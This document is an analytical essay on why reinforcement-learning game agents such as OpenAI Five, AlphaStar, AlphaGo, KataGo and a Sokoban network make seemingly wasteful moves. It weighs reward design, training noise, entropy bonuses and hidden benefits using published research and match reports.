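The gap is zero, so giving away the knight is not an error. Both moves lead to the same reward on average, so training doesn't favor either one. Which one the program plays may depend on its network's random initial weights.

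Keeping the knight and giving it away are exactly tied only if the knight would also make no difference in the one game in a hundred that the program still loses or draws. If keeping it would turn even a tenth of those games into wins, the probability of winning would rise from 0.99 to 0.991, and giving the knight away would be a small error. A program that estimates both probabilities as 0.99 may have found a real tie, or its estimates may be too imprecise to show the difference.

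A designer could break the tie with a discount. Suppose the program has a 99% chance of winning with or without the knight, but needs 20 more moves with it and 40 without it. If each move multiplies the reward by 0.999, the expected reward is $0.99\times0.999^{20}\approx0.970$ with the knight and $0.99\times0.999^{40}\approx0.951$ without it. But the discount can also make the program accept a lower chance of winning in order to win sooner. It would now choose a 98% chance of winning in 20 moves over a 99% chance of winning in 40.

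Another option is to subtract 0.01 from the reward for every piece lost. That lowers the value of the wasteful move to 0.98, but it also discourages good sacrifices. A sacrifice that raises the program's chance of winning from 0.990 to 0.995 is worth only 0.985 after the penalty. Each of these repairs removes some waste but introduces a new way for the program to play worse than it could.

The same logic applies to the economy in StarCraft II. OpenAI Five earned reward for every piece of gold, but a main agent in AlphaStar's final league earned none for collecting minerals. Once it had safely won a game, it could leave minerals in the ground or spend them badly without losing any reward. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* lists several questionable decisions from AlphaStar's matches against professionals, such as sending more workers to a mineral field than could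 mine it efficiently. A win-only reward permits this if it is harmless, but we can't assume that it was. Because that early league used private objectives, a bonus for some unit may also explain the behavior.

Indifference is also a poor explanation when the agent goes on to lose. In an exhibition match, the professional player MaNa beat a prototype of AlphaStar that had trained for only seven days. Several viewers thought the agent had been ahead. MaNa then kept threatening the agent's base with a single transport, and the agent marched its whole army back and forth in response. This looked more like a weakness MaNa had found and used than a rare loss from a position with a 99% chance of winning. David Silver, who led the project with Vinyals, thought so too, though he said it was hard to tell whether the short training, the new camera view or something else was responsible.

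### Slack moves in Go and chess

In Go, two players surround territory on a board, and whoever has more at the end wins, even if only by half a point. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, learned to win regardless of the margin. According to Silver (2016), the developers first trained it to predict expert moves and then to win games against itself. They also trained another network to predict which player would win from a given position, but not by how much.

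Human players noticed that AlphaGo "seems to be holding back its power", as the journal Nature put it in a remark quoted by the mathematics magazine Chalkdust. Nature explained that the program sometimes gave up material because it was maximising its chance of winning, whereas humans tend to maximise territory.

Such a slack move can have two explanations. Suppose AlphaGo is ten points ahead and can give up three of them to remove the opponent's last chance of a comeback. If that raises its probability of winning from 98% to 99%, the move is good, and a spectator who judges it by points is using the wrong measure. Late in a game, though, a program may let its lead shrink from two and a half points to half a point when it is certain to win either way. Nothing in its reward then favors keeping the extra points or giving them away.

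The same indifference to the margin makes a program play recklessly when it is losing. Losing by 50 points is no worse than losing by one, so an invasion that works one time in twenty is better than a certain narrow loss. Humans make desperate moves too, but they may also care about the score.

A contributor to the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame* argued that extra points late in the game could serve as a buffer against the program's blind spots. If AlphaGo rates one move 0.01 percentage points more likely to win than another, that difference may be smaller than the error in its estimates, and a wider lead might protect it from something it has overlooked. The contributor proposed choosing the move with the larger margin whenever the estimated probabilities were that close. On this argument, some slack moves would be errors even by the standard of winning, but the program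 couldn't detect them because its estimates for the moves were nearly equal.

The Go program KataGo has a more thorough remedy. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how its developer added the score to what the program maximises. If $x$ is the final lead in points, KataGo receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and in addition

$$u_{\text{score}}(x)=c\,f\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{b}\right).$$

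Here $b$ is the width of the board, usually 19, and $x_0$ is the program's estimated lead at the start of its search for a move. The function $f$ is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, steep in the middle and flat at the ends. The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

To see what a point is worth, take for $f$ the curve $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan$, which has this shape. Suppose KataGo expects to win by ten points and considers a move that would certainly cost it two of them. The score term falls by

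$$0.4\times\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\tfrac{2}{19}\right)\approx0.027.$$

The rewards for winning and losing differ by 2, so 0.027 is worth as much as 1.3 percentage points of winning probability. KataGo's reward therefore favors keeping the two points, even with a move that is 1 percentage point less likely to win. The flat ends of the curve limit this effect by stopping the program from pursuing huge but improbable gains.

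The developer wanted this to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap play. Somebody who studies a game with a program's help doesn't want to learn moves that throw away points. In a handicap game, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, so every move the program could make might look lost against a perfect opponent. The score then gives the program something to work towards. None of this implies that AlphaGo had been failing at its own task.

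Chess programs do something similar, which their developers call shuffling. A program in a winning position moves its pieces back and forth without getting closer to checkmate. Delay doesn't change the result as long as every move preserves the win, at least until the game approaches the limit of 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, when the rules allow a draw.

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is a free chess program modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing itself. In May 2020, Lc0 (2020) announced support for a "moves left head", an extra output with which the network predicts how long the game will last. *Road to Perfection* (Haque, 2021) lists it among the features that the original AlphaZero lacked. The program's search could use the prediction to pick the shorter of two winning routes. The developers also planned to use it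 when generating training games, which they hoped would keep the network from learning to shuffle, but they were only starting to train networks with the new output.

The first use only helps the program choose among good moves and doesn't change the network's estimate of its winning chances. If shuffling stops as soon as a program has a way to prefer short wins, this suggests that it could already find them but its objective didn't favor them. The evidence is not conclusive, because a program that needs to be given the distance to the end of the game may also have been unable to work out how to win from that position.

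### A fighting-game agent that had to look sensible

Players can find pointless moves irritating even when they do no harm. Tencent, the company behind the fighting game Naruto Mobile, faced this problem when it built an agent called Shūkai as a training partner for players. The developers, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), write in *Advancing DRL Agents in Commercial Fighting Games* that they wanted to prevent "confusing or seemingly illogical actions" that could put players off and reveal that they were fighting a machine.

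In Naruto Mobile, two ninjas fight each other, each with a few special skills that take time to recharge. Shūkai's basic reward at each step was the change in its own health minus the change in its opponent's, with the last step of the fight counting seven times as much. A skill that hits nothing changes nobody's health, so using it hurts the agent only if the skill would have been useful before it recharged. Casting the spell at bare ground in Dota 2 was similar, but it also carried a small penalty for the mana used.

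Zhang and colleagues changed the reward and the available actions. They identified three types of human player from recorded games and wrote a reward for each. The aggressive reward focuses on the opponent's remaining health, the cautious one prioritizes the agent's own health and resources, and the balanced one weighs all three. The cautious and balanced rewards therefore include resources, which the basic reward left out, though Zhang and colleagues don't publish how much weight resources get. They also added action masks, which remove certain actions before the policy chooses.

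They then used expert knowledge of the game to design a scoring system for behaviour, such as how sensibly a fighter uses a skill in a given situation. They compared over 120,000 games by the agents with games by experienced humans. The agents used their defensive escape and their strongest attack more precisely than the humans, and Zhang and colleagues report that the agents made fewer errors in carrying out skills. The agents were also more cautious and used ordinary attacks less. Their styles differed from one another as expected. For instance, the cautious agent scored highest for counter-attacking early in a fight, and the aggressive one scored lowest. The agents still fell short of the humans at the top of the scoring range.

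These measurements don't include a comparison with Shūkai before the repair. Every agent tested had one of the three style rewards, so we can't tell from the scores how many illogical actions the rewards and masks removed, or whether there were many to begin with. Zhang and colleagues report that the share of players who kept returning to the game rose by 4% on average after Shūkai was added. That result is for the whole system, so it is hard to attribute to more sensible use of skills.

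Some of Shūkai's weak play is deliberate. To make easier opponents, the developers delay its reactions and lower the probability that it carries out the action it has chosen. When Shūkai misses an obvious chance, the network may have chosen the right action but the program didn't carry it out. A beginner watching may mistake this for poor learning.

Suppose the repair worked, and Shūkai stopped firing skills at nothing. That wouldn't show that the old habit had been an error, because the developers had changed the reward, and with it the standard for what counts as an error. In the chess example, harmlessly giving away a knight becomes a mistake only once there is a penalty of 0.01 per piece, and training can then remove it. To find out whether the old habit had hurt Shūkai, one would have to judge both versions by the old standard, for instance by having the repaired agent fight the original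 and counting wins. If the repaired agent won more often, the habit had probably been hurting it, although the new reward might also have improved its play in other ways. If the two won equally often, the habit had made no difference. Zhang and colleagues report no such contest.

But Tencent wanted a partner that people would enjoy fighting and could sometimes beat, so the old habit of punching the air was a fault in either case, even when the agent won.

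We learn even less about the agent from an action mask than from a new reward. If the mask blocks a skill whenever no opponent is in range, the agent will never waste it that way, whatever it has learned. It may still give the skill a high probability in that situation, and go back to using it if the mask is removed.

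## How training leaves useless actions in place

Training may leave wasted spells in place even when the reward slightly discourages them. It removes them only if wasting a spell measurably worsens the agent's results and the agent tries the alternative often enough for the difference to affect what it learns. Both conditions can fail in several ways, some of which OpenAI and DeepMind have encountered.

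### Small losses hidden by luck

Suppose that in a certain situation an agent can cast a spell or hold it, and that casting it lowers the expected total reward by $d$. Single results vary much more than that, because they also depend on what nine other heroes do. Let $s$ be their standard deviation. If the agent tries an action $n$ times, the average result is typically off by $s/\sqrt n$, so the loss begins to show only when

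$$n\approx\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

With $s=1$ and $d=0.01$, that is 10,000 tries. Even then, luck could easily produce a difference this large. The agent needs $8(s/d)^2$ tries of each action, or 80,000, for the loss to be twice the standard error of the comparison.

In the invented example, casting at bare ground lowered the chance of winning by 0.003. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the result of an even game has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the drop begins to be detectable only after about 28,000 tries.

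OpenAI had far more data than that. Going by Berner and colleagues' figures for Rerun, the second agent, each update used 983,040 time steps, or about 49 games' worth. With 32 updates per iteration and more than 54,000 iterations, the total was roughly 85 million games' worth of play. A mistake possible in every game would come up tens of millions of times, but one possible in only one game out of 10,000 would come up about 8,500 times. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the network can also learn from similar situations. Still, a shortage of data explains mistakes in rare positions better than it explains common ones such as carelessly cast spells.

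A more serious problem for spells is that the loss from wasting one comes late. OpenAI's algorithm evaluated an action mostly by the next 20 or so time steps, less than three seconds, and by the network's estimate of how good the situation was by then. The direct weight of a reward fell by 5% with every step, so after a minute it was about one ten-billionth. If a hero lacks a spell in a fight a minute after wasting it, training can discourage the cast only if the network's estimate already fell when the spell became unavailable. The network received the cooldowns as input, so it could learn to lower its estimate, but its estimates had to be accurate enough to reflect a very small loss.

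Highly variable rewards may explain why an item called Divine Rapier hurt the agents in Rerun. A hero who dies drops the item, and any ally or enemy can pick it up. When the agents began to use it, their reward and skill both fell. OpenAI repeated the experiment without the item, and the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that rewards varied more when such a valuable item changed hands, which kept the network from learning reliable estimates. In the formula above, doubling $s$ quadruples the number of tries. The researchers didn't test this explanation, though, and the original OpenAI Five had coped with the item.

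### Randomness that training preserves

An agent that settles on one way of playing too early may never find a better one. OpenAI therefore used an entropy bonus, a term in training that favors spreading probability over several actions. If the action values $Q(a)$ in some situation are fixed, the agent's probabilities should then maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)\;-\;t\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\pi(a),$$

where $t$ is the size of the bonus. The solution makes each probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/t}$, a rule known as a softmax. An action that is worse than the best one by $d$ doesn't disappear. The agent chooses it $e^{-d/t}$ times as often as the best action:

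| Loss $d$ | $t=0.01$ | $t=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.05 | 0.007 | practically 0 |

OpenAI Five and Rerun both began with a bonus of 0.01 and ended with 0.001. The table is only an illustration. OpenAI rescaled the rewards during training, so a loss of 0.01 in the table isn't 0.01 in the published list of rewards. Real training also only approximates this solution.

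Small probabilities add up when there are many bad actions. OpenAI Five aimed some spells by picking one of 81 points on a grid. Suppose one point is best and the other 80 are each worse by 0.05. With $t=0.01$, the agent picks any particular bad point only 0.007 times as often as the best one, but it picks some bad point 35% of the time. With $t=0.001$, it almost never picks a bad point.

Frequent decisions also make it harder for an agent to save an ability. OpenAI Five made 7.5 decisions a second, so an available action with a 1% probability per decision occurs about every 13 seconds. To hold a spell for a minute, the agent must go 450 decisions without casting it. If the probability of casting it is 1% per decision, the agent has about a 1% chance of still having the spell after a minute. For a 90% chance, the probability of casting it must be about 0.023% per decision. This may be one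 reason the final agent used abilities with long cooldowns more readily than humans, though using them early may also have been good play.

Random draws can explain wasted spells in a public match only if the program was choosing its actions at random there. Berner and colleagues describe it as doing so. However, OpenAI's (2018) diagram of the network, dated 6 August, the day after the San Francisco match, labels the outputs "Sample/Argmax". Argmax means taking the most probable option, so the program could perhaps either draw at random or take the most probable action.

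Berner and colleagues also tested different sizes of the bonus early in training. The usual 0.01 worked best. Agents with a smaller bonus explored less and so improved more slowly, though even those with no bonus learned something. Agents with a larger bonus did much worse because their actions became too random. These results show that OpenAI had a good reason to accept some randomness. But the test measured playing strength, not wasted actions, so we don't know how many careless spells the bonus caused.

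Training explicitly rewarded this randomness, but that does little to support the objective reading, because the bonus was for unpredictability in general, not for casting spells at nothing. The bad cast is still an error under the coded reward, and the agent makes it because training was designed to leave some errors in place to aid learning.

### Wards dropped in the direction of travel

When OpenAI first trained the agents to place wards, a single part of the network's output determined both where a hero walked and where it put a ward. OpenAI explained after the August 2018 match that the agents often wasted wards by dropping them in what seemed to be the direction they were walking. The team suspected that this happened because the network was using its capacity mainly for movement.

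Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hero moves 1,000 times for every ward it places. If a change to the shared output improves each move by 0.00001 and makes each ward worse by 0.005, the moves gain a total of 0.01 for every 0.005 lost on a ward. Training would favor this change even though it makes the wards worse.

OpenAI split the output into two copies, one for movement and one for wards. Both started with the same parameters, so the ward copy at first had the same tendencies, and training had to correct them using the relatively few wards the agents placed.

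Separating the outputs for moving and warding may have improved ward placement, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison. Its diagram of 6 August shows the separate outputs, so the agents that had played the day before probably had them too, and spectators complained about those agents' wards. More than two weeks later, at The International, WIN.gg reported that the agents still sometimes placed numerous wards at questionable locations.

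The new output could also have solved only part of the problem, because it decides where to put a ward, while another part of the network decides whether to place one. When asked about the four wards on one spot, a developer answering questions with nadipity theorized that the agents drop wards to keep item slots free. If so, the location hardly matters, and a better output for choosing it wouldn't stop the agents from dropping wards.

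OpenAI made a similar change for teleporting, which takes a hero to a distant part of the map, by giving it a separate output. The agents had been using one output to choose targets for all spells and abilities, and they became very good at this in fights. But they teleported much more rarely, so according to Berner and colleagues, the learning signal for teleporting would have been drowned out.

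AlphaStar may have had a related problem. Vinyals and colleagues found that allowing it more actions per minute made it weaker. They suggest that the agent may have focused more on refining its control of units in combat and less on learning varied strategies.

### Commands that do nothing

Some useless commands never appear in a game because the AI can't choose them. OpenAI Five first chose a kind of action, such as attacking, moving or casting a particular spell, from a list. Filters had already removed the kinds that were impossible at that moment, for instance because a spell was still on cooldown or had no valid target nearby. In the two games against the world champions, about eight kinds remained on average.

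The network then chose the details, such as which of up to 189 visible units to target. The filters had checked that a valid target existed, but the network could still choose an invalid one. For example, a spell that can only heal teammates would pass the filter if a teammate was nearby, even if the network then aimed it at an enemy. OpenAI's program treated such a command as a no-op, meaning nothing happened.

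A no-op takes one time step, about 0.13 seconds. It uses no mana and doesn't start a cooldown. In a fight, the delay may matter. When a hero is only waiting, casting a spell at an invalid target has the same value as standing still, so $d=0$ and training doesn't favor either action. The entropy bonus favors using both.

The wasted spells that spectators saw were valid commands, because an invalid command produces no visible spell. Bare ground is a valid target for spells aimed at a location. A stricter filter could forbid casting these spells when no enemy is in sight, but it would also block good guesses about where a hidden enemy is.

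StarCraft II has many commands that make no difference. A player can order a unit to go where it is already going, or give two orders in quick succession so that the second cancels the first. Vinyals and colleagues note that distinct actions can lead to similar or identical behavior. In the final version of AlphaStar, they limited the agent to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. The word "non-duplicate" suggests that the agent could repeat a command without it counting towards the limit.

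### Clicks copied from human players

Human players give many useless commands. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines the second game between AlphaStar and the professional player MaNa. MaNa's busiest five seconds came early in the game, when he reached a rate of 615 actions per minute by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving them orders. Korzekwa wasn't sure why, but suggested he may have been warming up his fingers.

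AlphaStar could have learned "spam clicking", the habit of clicking more than necessary, from the human games it began by imitating. Human players can use the extra clicks to warm up their fingers, which AlphaStar doesn't need to do. According to Boing Boing, a critic named Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had picked up the habit and couldn't unlearn it. He thought DeepMind then had to loosen its limit on the agent's speed, which also allowed superhuman bursts of useful actions.

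Starting from human games wouldn't by itself preserve such a habit for long if it did harm. But in the final version, Vinyals and colleagues also penalized the agent throughout reinforcement learning when its action probabilities differed from those of the imitating network. If the penalty has the usual mathematical form and a weight of $\beta$, the best policy is

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\beta}.$$

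The entropy bonus pulls the agent towards choosing all actions equally often, whereas this penalty pulls it towards choosing them as often as humans do. If a useless click does no harm, the agent clicks at the human rate. If the click lowers the expected reward by $d$, the agent's ratio of clicking to doing nothing is $e^{-d/\beta}$ times the human ratio.

DeepMind had good reason to keep the penalty, which raised AlphaStar's Elo rating from 1,020 to 1,400 in a simplified test. That lead corresponds to winning about 90% of games against the version without it. Like the entropy bonus, the penalty can preserve useless actions and still produce a much stronger player.

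However, the evidence that AlphaStar spammed is weak. Korzekwa found that its fastest play against MaNa came in combat, with perfect accuracy and no spam clicking. It exceeded 400 actions per minute for five seconds on 14 occasions. In the second game it averaged only 180 actions per minute to MaNa's 270, and Korzekwa thought it was saving many of its limited actions for decisive fights. This counts against Pietikäinen's explanation of the bursts, since a click that helps to win a fight isn't spam. It doesn't rule out useless clicks at quieter moments, which Korzekwa didn't examine as closely. The formula would predict more useless clicks at those moments, because a wasted action does more harm in a fight.

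Forum commenters proposed two remedies for spam clicking. One was a very small penalty for each click, but its size would be hard to get right. At 180 actions per minute, a ten-minute game has 1,800 actions, so a penalty of 0.0001 per action adds up to 0.18. A win and a loss differ by 2 in AlphaStar's reward, so the agent could gain as much by doing nothing all game as by raising its chance of winning by 9 percentage points. A penalty a hundred times smaller would hardly distort its play, but it would also be much harder to detect amid the normal variation in a game.

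The other proposal was that a program could replay the human games before training and delete the clicks that changed nothing. This looks like the better remedy, because it would change both the habits the agent starts with and the human play that the later penalty keeps it close to. The risk is that the program might delete a click that did have an effect, perhaps one that only mattered much later.

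### Skills the agents never acquired

Sometimes an agent wastes an ability by not using it. Jickling found it bizarre that one hero never used its Hand of Midas, an item that yields gold, since the agents were supposed to be good at gathering resources.

A hidden objective is an especially poor explanation here. OpenAI's reward function gave 0.006 for each unit of gold, so an activation that brought in a hypothetical 150 gold would earn 0.9, more than twice the reward for a last hit. The gold also arrives immediately, so neither a long delay nor a weak signal explains why the agent failed to learn this. The agent may have rarely owned the item in training, or stopped trying it early. It may also have been unable to activate the item at all. OpenAI started with a small set of actions and expanded it gradually, while a script bought the items.

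Berner and colleagues report that when they added a new action, the agent sometimes quickly learned never to take it, and so never discovered the few situations in which it helped. Even a useful action can do more harm than good while the agent is still using it badly. Suppose that at first the new action earns 0.2 less reward on average than the best action. With an entropy bonus of 0.01, the agent then chooses it $e^{-20}$ times as often as the best action, which is about once in 24,000 games for one hero. At that rate, 10,000 tries would take 240 million games' worth of play, nearly three times as much as Rerun had in total.

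OpenAI dealt with this by introducing new actions slowly. One was buyback, which lets a dead hero pay gold to return to the game at once. When OpenAI moved control of buyback from a script to the network all at once, the network used it badly. The agents then adapted their whole strategy to games in which both teammates and opponents misused buyback, and they became much weaker. So OpenAI let the network control buyback in a small share of games and gradually raised the share to 100%, slowing down whenever the agents lost skill.

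The agents also needed help with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Early in training they always lost to it, and by the time they were strong enough to win, they had learned to stay away. OpenAI therefore varied Roshan's health at random between zero and full, so that even weak agents sometimes won and learned that the fight could be worthwhile. WIN.gg thought that the agents spent too much time in Roshan's pit at The International, so the change had fixed the avoidance but may have caused the opposite problem.

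Other skills remained weak. The hero Earthshaker has a spell called Fissure, which raises a barrier across the ground. According to Berner and colleagues, the agents had trouble with the spell's geometry, and OpenAI Five's win predictions gave the hero a low value. PC Gamer reports that when a human blocked an agent's path with a fissure in the August match, the agent just stood there instead of trying to escape. The reporter wondered whether it was confused. It may have had no way out, but the two accounts together suggest that the network hadn't learned to handle the barrier well.

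The agents never learned to time their actions within a time step. They could delay an action by up to three frames, or a tenth of a second, but OpenAI found that they played better if the program always acted at the start of the step. An ability that offers so little benefit is hard to learn, and until the agent learns it, using it at random only adds noise.

### AlphaStar's walled-in army

AlphaStar made a more elaborate mistake while playing Terran, the StarCraft II race whose buildings can lift off and fly. The 2019 forum post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* describes how AlphaStar surrounded its newly built units with its own factories, so the units couldn't get out. It could have lifted a factory out of the way, but it destroyed one instead and began rebuilding it before the units had left.

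The post treats this as a sign that AlphaStar lacked causal reasoning, the ability to think "if I do this, my opponent could do that, so I should do something else". It argues that AlphaStar's league only imitated the results of such reasoning. If some agents used a bad strategy and others learned to beat it, the bad strategy died out without any agent having to think about why it was bad. To cover as many strategies as humans can consider, the league would need more computing power than even DeepMind could afford. The post predicts that an agent trained this way will do badly against anything its league hasn't already tried.

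One commenter replied that causal reasoning is just another kind of computation, so training could eventually find it, although it might need a much larger network and a lot of time. The commenter pointed to AlphaZero, whose network plays Go at a professional level even without searching through possible moves, including in positions that never came up in training, and asked how this differs from reasoning. Another participant objected that AlphaZero could learn from searching through moves during training, which isn't feasible in StarCraft II because there are too many possible actions and too much hidden information. The first commenter thought that the search made learning faster and more stable, but not different in kind.

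The same commenter suspected that the walled-in army came from the version of AlphaStar that had only imitated humans. Human experts seldom lock up their own army, so their games contain few examples of how to free it. But another reader traced the recording to the middle version, which had 27 days of league training and ranked in the top 0.5% of players. The commenter then accepted the example as fair and expected the final version to make the same kind of mistake. AlphaStar later won four of five exhibition games against Serral, the 2018 world champion. Even in those games, according to the post, it left gaps between its buildings, so enemy units could get in and kill its workers.

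Participants in the discussion disagreed about why AlphaStar hadn't learned to avoid trapping its own units, and one game isn't enough to tell who was right. None of them suggested that its reward favored doing so. The post offers grounds for a simpler explanation than a missing ability to reason: it notes that the location of any one building matters little, while the layout of the whole base matters a lot. A single badly placed factory is therefore a small loss, which training has trouble detecting. Destroying an obstacle and replacing a lost factory are also sensible habits in most games, and an agent that had learned each separately could easily do one straight after the other.

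## Actions that look useless because the observer missed their effect

The competence reading and the objective reading both depend on the spectator knowing what an action did. But an action can help the agent win through an effect that no spectator considered, in which case the agent has made no mistake and has no hidden objective. In the notation used earlier, the spectator has the right reward $R$ but the wrong estimate of $Q_R(s,a)$.

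### Razes cast out of sight

The clearest case comes from an earlier OpenAI bot, which played one-on-one Dota 2 in 2017. Its hero attacked with razes, blasts that damage anything a certain distance in front of the hero. On 10 August the bot beat Sumail, a top one-on-one professional, six games to none. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), Sumail pointed out that the bot had learned to cast razes from where its enemy couldn't see it.

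The developers traced this to a rule they hadn't known about, involving an item called the magic wand. According to Dotacoach's *Magic Wand*, the wand gains a charge whenever a visible enemy within a range of 1,200 uses an ability. Its owner can later spend the charges, each of which instantly restores 15 health and 15 mana. Casting ten razes from the fog of war instead of in plain view can therefore deny the opponent 150 health and 150 mana. The game's makers introduced this rule on purpose, and the item's version history on Gamepedia lists it as a change to how the wand gains charges.

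The bot can learn to hide its casts through self-play without anyone telling it the rule. If opponents who gain fewer charges heal less and lose more often, self-play makes hidden casts more likely, even if nobody on the team knows why they help.

The timing also fits this explanation. On the Monday of that week, the professional Pajkatt beat the bot by buying a wand unusually early, which it had never faced in training. OpenAI then added this purchase to the item choices that the bots could use in training. By Thursday, Sumail was playing a version that hid its casts. OpenAI doesn't connect the hiding to the training change, and the habit may be older, but training against early wands would have made hiding more valuable.

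In this case, the place from which the bot cast its razes lacked an obvious purpose, but OpenAI doesn't say that the razes missed or that any spectator thought them wasted. OpenAI also describes no experiment that confirms the explanation, and hiding presumably had the second benefit of giving the opponent less warning.

### Health given away in the first wave

On the Wednesday of the same week, the team tested its latest bot, which lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. This looked like a fault, and the developers considered going back to an older version until they noticed that the bot played superbly afterwards. OpenAI concluded that the early losses were bait that drew the other bots into attacking too aggressively.

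With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the bait, and the odd behavior went away. This fits OpenAI's explanation, but more training would also have removed the behavior if losing health had been a plain mistake. The better evidence is that the developers saw the other bots overreach in the games and the bot that had lost health go on to do well.

No one knows whether the bait would have fooled a human. A professional player, Arteezy, was due at four that afternoon, so the team had Monday's version play the first wave and the new bot play the rest. The combined bot beat him ten games to none.

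### Salves, smoke and dust

For OpenAI Five, the later five-player system, the evidence for hidden benefits is weaker. The best example is probably the agents' use of healing salves in the middle of fights. This involves no unknown rule, but a spectator might overlook how little a salve cost these agents.

The agents could use salves freely partly because of the match's special rules. OpenAI allowed five invulnerable couriers, and Jickling saw the agents use them constantly to bring more salves. OpenAI had also removed the tango, another healing item. A hero uses a tango by eating a tree, and nadipity explained that the team hadn't initially told the agents about all the trees. A human with one vulnerable courier for the whole team would have had more reason to save a salve for a quiet moment.

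Jickling thought that even a cancelled salve could decide a fight, but described no fight in which one did. Recordings could help check this. A hero that leaves a fight with 30 health after gaining 50 from a cancelled salve would probably have died without it. If most heroes that used salves this way died anyway or finished with plenty of health, the salves were mostly wasted.

Jickling also reports a more speculative explanation from the developers, who guessed that the agents used smoke and dust to make room for other items. A hero can use only the items in its main inventory slots. Anything that doesn't fit goes into a backpack, where it has no effect until it moves to a main slot.

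A human with full slots would swap the smoke for the better item, but the networks couldn't because a script controlled swapping. OpenAI trained a version that learned to swap items reasonably well, but it did no better than the script, and the team removed it before the match against OG while trying to fix unstable training. Another script bought the consumables, so smoke could arrive whether or not it was useful to the hero. Using it immediately might have been the quickest way to free a slot. If so, the action was sensible for an agent that couldn't swap items, though it would be wasteful for a human.

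In April 2019, nadipity described something close to this. When the courier delivered an unwanted item, the hero would often use it right away, especially if its slots were full and a better item was stuck in the backpack. This account is stronger than the guess from the previous August because it describes when the behavior tended to happen, but it gives no counts and concerns a later version of the agents. When asked about the clumped wards, a colleague of nadipity's said the team could only theorize about such learned habits.

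### Early buybacks

OpenAI Five also surprised people by paying to revive dead heroes early in the game. Human players usually save their gold to do this at a critical moment. In an analysis of the two games against OG, Dotabuff, a Dota 2 statistics site, observed that from around level nine the agents bought back most of their heroes instantly and "seemingly unnecessarily". A revived hero often went off to kill neutral monsters for gold, which is usually a sign of frustration in a human player.

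Dotabuff nevertheless thought the buybacks made sense. They kept the team ahead in experience, kept its creeps advancing, and made all five heroes available for a fight. The agents also divided their gold more evenly than human teams do, so no hero's buyback was very expensive.

In a message during the first game, quoted by Player.One (2019), Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, wrote that in test games the humans would laugh at the buybacks and then lose. OG also lost, conceding after just under 40 minutes. But the win doesn't show that the buybacks helped, because an agent that wins nearly all its games will win after almost anything it does, including things that slightly hurt it. To tell whether they helped, we would need to know how often the agents won similar games without them.

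Player.One also reports a less flattering explanation from Brockman, that the agents generally favored short-term gains. The coded reward may have encouraged this, since it didn't penalize spending gold. Suppose a hero would otherwise be dead for another 40 seconds and can earn 300 gold a minute. Buying back lets it earn 200 gold, which adds a reward of 1.2 before the decay factor, or about 0.43 after 20 minutes of play. In exchange, the hero gives up only the items it would have bought with the buyback gold, whose benefits come later. So the buybacks could have helped the agents win, the reward could have made buying back too attractive, or both.

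### A Sokoban network that walks in circles

Experiments on Sokoban, a much simpler game, give better evidence. The player pushes boxes around a small grid until each one stands on a target. Because the player can't pull, a single bad push can make the level unsolvable. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that sometimes walks in a circle back to where it started without touching a box.

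This can help the network, though it looks wasteful because the network loses 0.1 for every step. It gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. The network is recurrent, which means it carries an internal memory from one step to the next, so every step, even a useless one, gives it another round of computation to improve its plan.

Waiting loses a considerable amount of reward because later rewards are discounted. Without counting the rewards for single boxes, a level that takes 30 steps to solve is worth about 2.0 at the start under the researchers' discount factor of 0.97. Six steps of pacing reduce that to about 1.1. A level that the network never solves is worth about −3.2, because the penalties continue until the limit of 120 steps. If the network would solve a level 70% of the time without pacing, six steps of pacing increase the expected reward only if they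 raise this to more than about 84%. On average, six steps of extra computation let it solve only 4.7% more levels, so pacing every time would lose reward. Pacing could still gain reward on levels where the first plan is unusually bad, and the network does pace only occasionally.

To test whether the circles served this purpose, Taufeeque and colleagues made the network stand still at the start of a level while it continued to compute. Most circles began within the first five steps of a level, and six of these "thinking steps" eliminated about 75% of those early circles. If the circles were accidents occurring at a constant rate, standing still first shouldn't have reduced their number.

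The researchers also recorded 13,702 individual circles and, just before the network began a circle of $N$ steps, made it stand still for $N$ steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed the same path as it had after the real circle for at least 30 steps. For comparison, half of the training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer.

The replacement didn't always prevent pacing. In 82.4% of cases, the network made no circle during the next $N$ steps, compared with 98.8% after a real circle. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the work, describes this as 82% of the circles disappearing, which slightly overstates the result because a circle could still come later. This test also looks only at moments when the network was about to pace, and if that pacing was accidental, it might not have happened again anyway.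 The first test avoids that problem because it counts circles across all levels.

The original network could not choose to stand still, so Taufeeque and colleagues trained new versions that could, and varied the penalty for doing so from 0.1, the same as for a move, down to 0.05. When the penalty was lower, the networks stood still more, but the total number of steps spent standing still or circling stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the networks had been circling to gain time, and that they switched to standing still when it carried a smaller penalty. If they had stood still merely because the penalty was low, the total should have gone up.

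The researchers also tracked the plan as it improved. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity where the boxes would go. They scored its predictions with F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 100% that penalizes both false alarms and misses. At the start of a circle the score was 51%, compared with 68% at similar times in other games. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 outside circles. Some of the faster improvement may reflect the lower starting score, which left more room to improve.

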